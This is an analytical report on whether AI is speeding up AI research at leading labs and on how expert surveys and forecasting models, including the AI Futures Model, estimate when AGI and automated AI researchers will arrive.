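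A smaller correction concerns Claude Mythos Preview, whose score in April was well above Anthropic's trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos and found that the data then fit a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, Anthropic did accelerate, but part of the apparent speedup came from introducing a larger kind of model.

### Cotra's estimate of the increase in labour

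If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Her first step splits effective compute into training compute and algorithms, because AI assistance mainly speeds up the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling of effective compute a year, two in total. For the total to rise to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. More generally, if overall progress speeds up by a factor *s*, and training compute used to contribute *r* times as many doublings as algorithms, then algorithmic progress has to speed up by

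*s* + (*s* − 1)*r*.

Cotra's figure for a full doubling is about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to *r* between 0.5 and 1. She widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Her figure may be too low, because the industry-wide rates found by Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues give an *r* of about 1.5 and a figure of 3.5. Those rates are fivefold a year for growth in training compute and 2.83-fold for improvement in algorithms. This step also assumes that a capability index rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, which is roughly true at best.

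The second step divides research into labour and experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

algorithmic progress = labour^*w* × experiment compute^(1 − *w*).

She assumes that the two matter about equally, so *w* is 0.5. If AI doesn't increase the supply of chips for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

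Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose each year's worth of algorithmic progress takes 1.5 times as much research input as the year before, and hiring and new chips normally supply the increase. A company that makes two years' progress in one year needs 1.5² = 2.25 times the input to keep up that pace, but its usual growth supplies only 1.5 times. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.5 through labour alone, which requires multiplying labour by 1.5² = 2.25. An uplift of 4 at the start of the year would therefore have to reach 9 by the end. She puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10, equivalent to giving Anthropic's researchers ten days for every calendar day.

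The result changes a lot if one of the earlier assumptions is wrong. The table applies the formulas above and does not yet account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Except where stated, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0.5.

| Assumption | Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubled overall progress | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
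| AI caused only dprkay's steeper slope | 1.63 | 2.3 | 5 |
| AI caused the 1.4-fold speed-up that includes all developers | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Training compute contributed half as much as algorithms | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Labour matters more than experiments (*w* = 0.7) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Experiments matter more than labour (*w* = 0.3) | 2 | 3 | 39 |

An uplift of 39 is hard to believe, so anyone who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck has reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling. If Anthropic had doubled its computing power for experiments relative to the old trend, the labour uplift needed would halve. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the calculation doesn't apply.

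Cotra's argument is valid, and the direction of each step is hard to dispute. But her conclusion that researcher uplift must exceed the overall speed-up is much better supported than the figure of 10. She finds some support for that figure in informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12, but such polls have a poor record.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with AI tools. The tools were also far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is a poor guide to AI's effect at Anthropic in late 2026. The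 programmers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss, because people won't necessarily judge their speed more accurately when they use better models.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. A trial that omits the tasks where AI helps most will underestimate its benefit.

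Surveys are easier to run than trials. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both answers can be right, since a person who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked much faster, but may not have bothered with the chart otherwise. Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people, so some of them may have been right, but the trial's result gives some reason to doubt their estimates.

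Anthropic's own surveys have similar problems. The median employee reported a fourfold increase in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one straightforward reading, this means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this very unlikely. METR had earlier criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The later figure of 12 came from emoji votes on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

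### What eight times as much code implies

Code output can be measured without relying on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

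Kwa estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of their work is no faster, the same Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

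But a line of code written in 2026 may contribute less than one written in 2023. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. With AI, people also write programs they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include one that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. He considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though some of his colleagues disagree.

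This is far below Cotra's 10. Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period and leaves out help with work other than coding, so the true uplift in October was probably higher. But a labour uplift of 2.8 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.7 under Cotra's equal weights, and overall progress by about 1.3. That is close to METR's estimate when it includes all developers and well short of 1.9. Either AI was helping with much more than code, uplift grew very quickly over the summer, or AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

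### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's own AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

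A company can have AI make nearly all its code changes and see no clear change in how fast its models improve. By September AI was making 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese analysis. Only 11.9% of requests to merge new code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Neither percentage measures speed, because an engineer who corrects an AI five times may still finish a day's work in an hour, or may spend the day fixing code that the AI wrote in a minute.

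DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different a few weeks later, in an interview on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. In that sense, his claim is compatible with the October finding that AI was automating some components. He may also have seen a change since October. But an interview about a successful product is weaker evidence than a safety report with measurements, and releasing models more often does not necessarily mean improving them faster.

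OpenAI's position lies between the two. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and many felt that research was going meaningfully faster. The company still expected overall progress to lag behind those measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

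### Measurements that would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a company to train models of the same size class with its best methods from each month and record how much computing power each model needs to reach a fixed score. This test would not rely on researchers' opinions or code. The results would show whether algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, replacing the first step of Cotra's argument with data. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. Naam calls on Anthropic to release data as detailed as those in OpenAI's November report on research acceleration, which tracks agent use, experiments and OpenAI's own ECI side by side.

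Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research still requires an experiment. Programmers may refuse to work without AI, but they would probably accept the previous model for some projects. A company could randomly assign research projects either its newest model or the previous one, then compare how long each group takes to reach results that another team can confirm. This would measure only the benefit of the latest improvement, but repeating it with each new model would build a record of those benefits. A law could also create a test unintentionally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model in their research, according to Huxiu. If AI is driving progress, such delays should slow it measurably.

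Even if nobody runs these tests, future results will help to separate the explanations. If Anthropic only caught up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, its index should keep rising at about 29 points a year, just as OpenAI's kept to its own new rate after 2024. If AI is doing more of the research with each generation of models, the index should rise faster and faster, unless the gain is canceled by new ideas getting harder to find or by a shortage of chips. Distinguishing the two will require harder benchmarks, because Anthropic's are already approaching saturation.

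## What surveys of experts say about when AGI will arrive

Surveys ask AI researchers directly when AGI will arrive. Measurements of how fast AI is improving give a date only if someone also decides how much further it has to go. Pollsters have surveyed researchers since the early 1970s, and the typical answer has usually been that AGI is about 25 to 50 years away.

### Polls before 2016

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take computing to reach "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. These percentages add to only 62, so they may be numbers of people, with five of the 67 not answering. Either way, the median listed answer was 50 years,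 or about 2022.

Later polls gave very different results depending on the audience. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since AI's founding workshop, 123 people estimated the earliest that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never." Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2045 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research. People who attend a conference on AGI usually already believe it is achievable, so this gap is weak evidence of how opinion in the field changed between 2006 and 2009.

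Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is much less demanding than the later "every task" definition. The table gives each group's median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
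|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Three of the four groups gave a median of 2048 or 2050. The overall median, which people often quote, is 2040 because the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies. "Around 2050" is therefore a better summary of what AI researchers in general thought at the time, although two of the groups gave only 26 and 29 replies.

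Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the medians. This barely affects the 50% date, for which only 4% answered "never". For the 90% date, 16.5% did, so including them would push the median later than 2075.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking nearly the same questions each time. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than relying on attendees of a particular conference. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people responded in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

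The 2016 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, which was 45 years away. The date was almost the same in the 2022 survey, 2060, but by then it was 38 years away. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, 24 years away.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two of these surveys and are the obvious explanation for the 13-year change. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

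The answers about specific abilities changed much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven of them moving later. Researchers seem to have become much more optimistic about AI in general without changing their minds much about when it will gain particular abilities.

The 2023 dates also conflict with each other. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years to do every task better than human workers, whose tasks include proving theorems. Different people answered the two questions. Like the researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had come, these numbers are better read as impressions than as calculations.

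AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 and published its report in September 2026. The report's subtitle describes researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". On open mathematical problems, however, the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, a few years later than the 2023 forecast. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations came out the same month as the report.

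Publication delays are a serious weakness when the subject changes this fast. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, but its respondents had answered in autumn 2023, a year before the first reasoning models. The 2024 answers also came before most of the progress in mathematics and long software tasks.

### How three answers become a headline

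AI Impacts calculates its 2047 forecast from respondents' answers rather than asking them to name a year. It asks half of them how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Analysts then fit a gamma curve, whose shape and timescale depend on two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. Finally, they average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

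Suppose only three researchers had answered in 2023. Ana gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities, Ben gives 10, 40 and 100, and Chloe gives 50, 200 and 500. Gamma curves fitted to their answers give roughly these probabilities:

| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 24% | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| 45 | 85% | 55% | 9% | 50% | 55% |
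| 80 | 98% | 81% | 19% | 66% | 81% |
| 165 | 100% | 98% | 42% | 80% | 98% |

The average reaches 50% after 45 years, so the headline would be that researchers expect HLMI in 2068. Ana's 50% date is 2043, Ben's is 2063 and Chloe's is 2223. Ana's answers are the median answers real respondents gave to this version of the question in 2023.

Chloe's forecast has little effect on when the average reaches 50%, but a large effect on when it reaches higher probabilities. The average would reach 80% within about 60 years without her forecast, but takes 165 years with it. Similarly, the early part of an average curve depends mostly on the optimists. For example, the forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 came largely from a minority who thought it was very close.

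A gamma curve can also fit a respondent's answers poorly, because its two adjustable numbers can't always match three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a respondent who put the chance at 90% within 150 years, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, because the errors, though large for some individuals, mostly cancel out across respondents.

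### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two versions of the question give different forecasts, even though both ask for points on the same curve. In 2023 the combined 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among people asked to name years and 34 years away among people asked to name probabilities.

The same difference appears in the raw answers. The median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions of the question at random, so the wording must have caused the gap.

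One possible reason is that people treat the numbers in a question as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like. Someone who has to supply a date for 90% may not stop to consider that they would never be 90% sure. Someone with little idea about the next 40 years can simply write 50%. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give both equal weight, which is reasonable. But it means that the date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057, and that the choice of wording matters more than everything that happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. (The change of opinion was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the 2022 survey's combined 37 or 38.)

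### Asking about tasks or occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047, but the 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, was 2116. In the 2022 survey, the FAOL date was 2164. The HLMI and FAOL dates were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

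An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that they would not think of when asked about "every task". Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about jobs, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines.

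Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The HLMI curve reaches about 80% around 2110. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, respondents would have to put the chance of a permanent disruption at well over a third to bring that 80% down to 50%.

Physical work isn't a very convincing explanation either. When respondents named one of the last occupations to become automatable, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientists (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and managers (49). Plumbers and electricians were not in the top five categories. AI researchers apparently thought jobs like their own would be among the hardest to automate.

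The two remaining explanations, the concrete examples and the confusion with adoption, probably both contribute, but the survey data aren't enough to separate their effects. Researchers could easily test the first by asking a random half of respondents about the four occupations before the HLMI question as well.

The size of the gap is a good reason not to quote either date alone. Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so the public mostly hears the earlier of the survey's two dates.

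### How to pool the answers

There are other ways to combine forecasts than averaging curves, but averaging the years directly would not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

A more promising method is to average the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. If the second person had said 0.1%, the ordinary average would hardly change (5.05%), but the geometric one would fall to 1.0%. This makes sense if people who say 0.1% have good reasons to be so sure. But many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in a given year that a single one would pull the result to that extreme.

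Adamczewski instead took the median probability in each year, and he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116. The median curve rises later and then more steeply because small groups at either end pull an average towards them but have little effect on a median. This is also why the middle value in the invented example reaches 80% long before the average does.

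Adamczewski recommends reporting that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Giving two dates is better than giving one because it stops readers from treating the median as a prediction. It is less clear whether the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should be combined. Combining them is right if they describe the same event and the wording merely confuses people, but if respondents meant two different things, the combined date of 2073 describes neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining them, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

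His most useful addition is the range of opinion, which shows that the experts are too divided for a single pooled number to describe them well. The middle half of their probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. On FAOL, for the years from 2080 to 2100, one large group of experts is near 0% and another is near 100%.

The researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Only 10% said their view differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's. Yet among those who named years, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years away at the 85th.

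### Who replies

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. The comment was mainly about the questions on risk, but the objection also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to spend time on a survey about it.

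Even a modest difference in views between the researchers who replied and those who didn't could skew the result substantially. If the 15% who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the 85% who didn't would give it 30%, the average for everyone invited is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. A large sample doesn't correct this, because it reduces only random error. But nobody knows whether such a difference exists, or in which direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies, for instance, may expect AGI sooner than most and also be too busy to reply.

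Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so changing their share of the sample would change a survey's overall forecast even if nobody changed their mind.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same panel of people repeatedly, which can help distinguish changes of mind from changes in who replies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

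Answers to the repeated questions suggest that opinion has moved gradually. In mid-2025 and in April and May 2026, panellists used a ten-level scale to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Level 7 is comparable to the impact of credit cards and level 8 to that of electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

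The 2026 round also covered AGI, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines as a system for sale that outperforms top professionals at all kinds of desk work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise if AI helps people get better at their jobs.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

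The experts therefore give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. Their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), if the curve runs straight between 2050 and 2065. By the same arithmetic, they give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

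Asking separately whether AGI will arrive this century is an improvement on the gamma curves, which treat every respondent as certain that it will arrive eventually. It also makes the panel's dates look closer to those of AI Impacts than they are. The panel's 2050 is only three years after the earlier survey's 2047, but it is for an easier milestone, which leaves out physical work and allows for a much more expensive machine. The panellists also answered two and a half years later, and still gave a later date despite having seen a great deal more progress. This may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI researchers.

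The experts also expect a long gap between AI that is good at software and AI that is good at everything. Their median date for AI to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2030, about twenty years before their conditional date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028. Someone who thinks skill in software will quickly spread to other work, or that automated AI researchers will speed up everything else, would expect a much shorter gap.

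### What the panel's questions actually ask

The institute asks the panel for the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen. It has a good reason to ask about the panellists' agreement rather than about when AGI will exist. Nobody is going to test a system on the tasks of every office job, so a question about whether AGI exists might never get a clear answer, but anyone can count the panellists' votes.

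The two dates could still differ by years. If a system met the definition in 2035 but most panellists didn't accept it until 2039, a forecaster who foresaw this would correctly answer 2039. Panellists could also accept a system too early, if it impressed them in their own fields and they assumed it was just as good in others. Late acceptance seems more likely, because the definition covers every occupation and a sceptic could reject a system by finding one exception.

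A similar question had already caused a dispute in 2025. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

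A reader replied that this misreported the experts' answers. The survey had asked them to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to the world. The average expert expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario.

Two forecasters can expect the same share of the panel to choose "rapid" and still disagree about how likely it is to win a majority, so an expected share of votes is not a probability. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. Another might think there is a 46% chance that just over half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also gives an expected share of about 23%.

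The word "closely" also matters, because a panellist could vote for the rapid scenario as the best match of the three even if AI has cured no cancers and written no prize-worthy novels. Reporting the answer as a 23% chance of the whole description therefore probably overstated how likely the experts thought it was.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording of its report without changing the data. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will consider the rapid scenario the closest match, and that a scenario can be the closest match even if only some of the claims in its description hold. The text of the institute's 2026 article on AGI states the question accurately, but the heading still gives 2050 as the median forecast for when AGI "will occur", without mentioning the panel's vote.

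## Forecasts built from models and trends

People who build forecasting models have to write down how they arrived at a date, which survey respondents rarely do. Modelers choose a measurable quantity, estimate what level of it a milestone requires, and calculate when the quantity will reach that level. The assumptions may be poor, but a critic can change one and see how far the date moves.

### Biological anchors

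In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model of this kind, biological anchors. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. She then projected how much computation developers could buy for a training run each year, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. In the model, AGI arrives in the first year that developers can buy enough. Because the requirement was very uncertain, she gave it a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, which produced a probability curve for AGI's arrival with a median of 2050.

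Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on budgets and chip prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She wrote at the time that she had done very little research on this input.

One such error can shift a forecast by several years, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AGI needs 10^12 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and AGI is 18 years away. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold and AGI is less than 12 years away.

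### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses trends in what AI systems can do instead of Cotra's comparison with the brain.

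The model simulates a leading AI company. Its inputs are training compute, chips for experiments, and the labour of human researchers and AI. Labour and experiments produce better algorithms, which multiply training compute to give effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and adds to the company's research labour, which starts the loop again.

AI can help with research in two ways. Automated coding lets researchers set up experiments faster, but the supply of chips still limits how many they can run. Better research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) gets more out of each experiment. In August 2026, Lifland assumed that the best researcher's taste was worth about four times the median researcher's.

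The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at programming that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researchers' taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group says its step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

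Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips only if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, basing some on data and others on intuition. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short.

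### A three-number version

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a much simpler way to forecast the AC. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If today's uplift is *u*, an AC corresponds to an uplift of *v*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the AC is

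*d* × log₂((*v* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

months away. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *u*, 20 for *v* and 5 months for *d*. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives an AC in May 2028. The table changes one of his three numbers at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months from August 2026 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
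| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift hardly affects the date, although it seems like the most speculative number. Today's uplift matters far more, and its values in the table all come from evidence. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in its second trial with programmers, which probably underestimated the benefit. Disagreement about how useful AI is now therefore changes the forecast by more than two and a half years.

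The doubling time is also based partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor.

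### How the forecasts moved in a year

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median | Halstead's AC median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December model gave later dates than the model behind *AI 2027*, which had predicted a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028. The forecast moved three to five years later mainly because the December model better represented how automation speeds up research, and less because of new evidence.

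The next change did come from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an AC from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

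In August the group added two more ways of estimating how much effective compute an AC needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

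The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave the AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it a 90% chance by October 2070. Both forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a model run that imitates *AI 2027* reaches this pace only around April 2027, so actual progress seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario.

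All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They supported the new forecast with several calculations:

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, linear | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without further acceleration |
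| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last, at a steadily rising rate |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The shares of research tasks that AI automates keep following their trend |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift keeps growing exponentially |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips |
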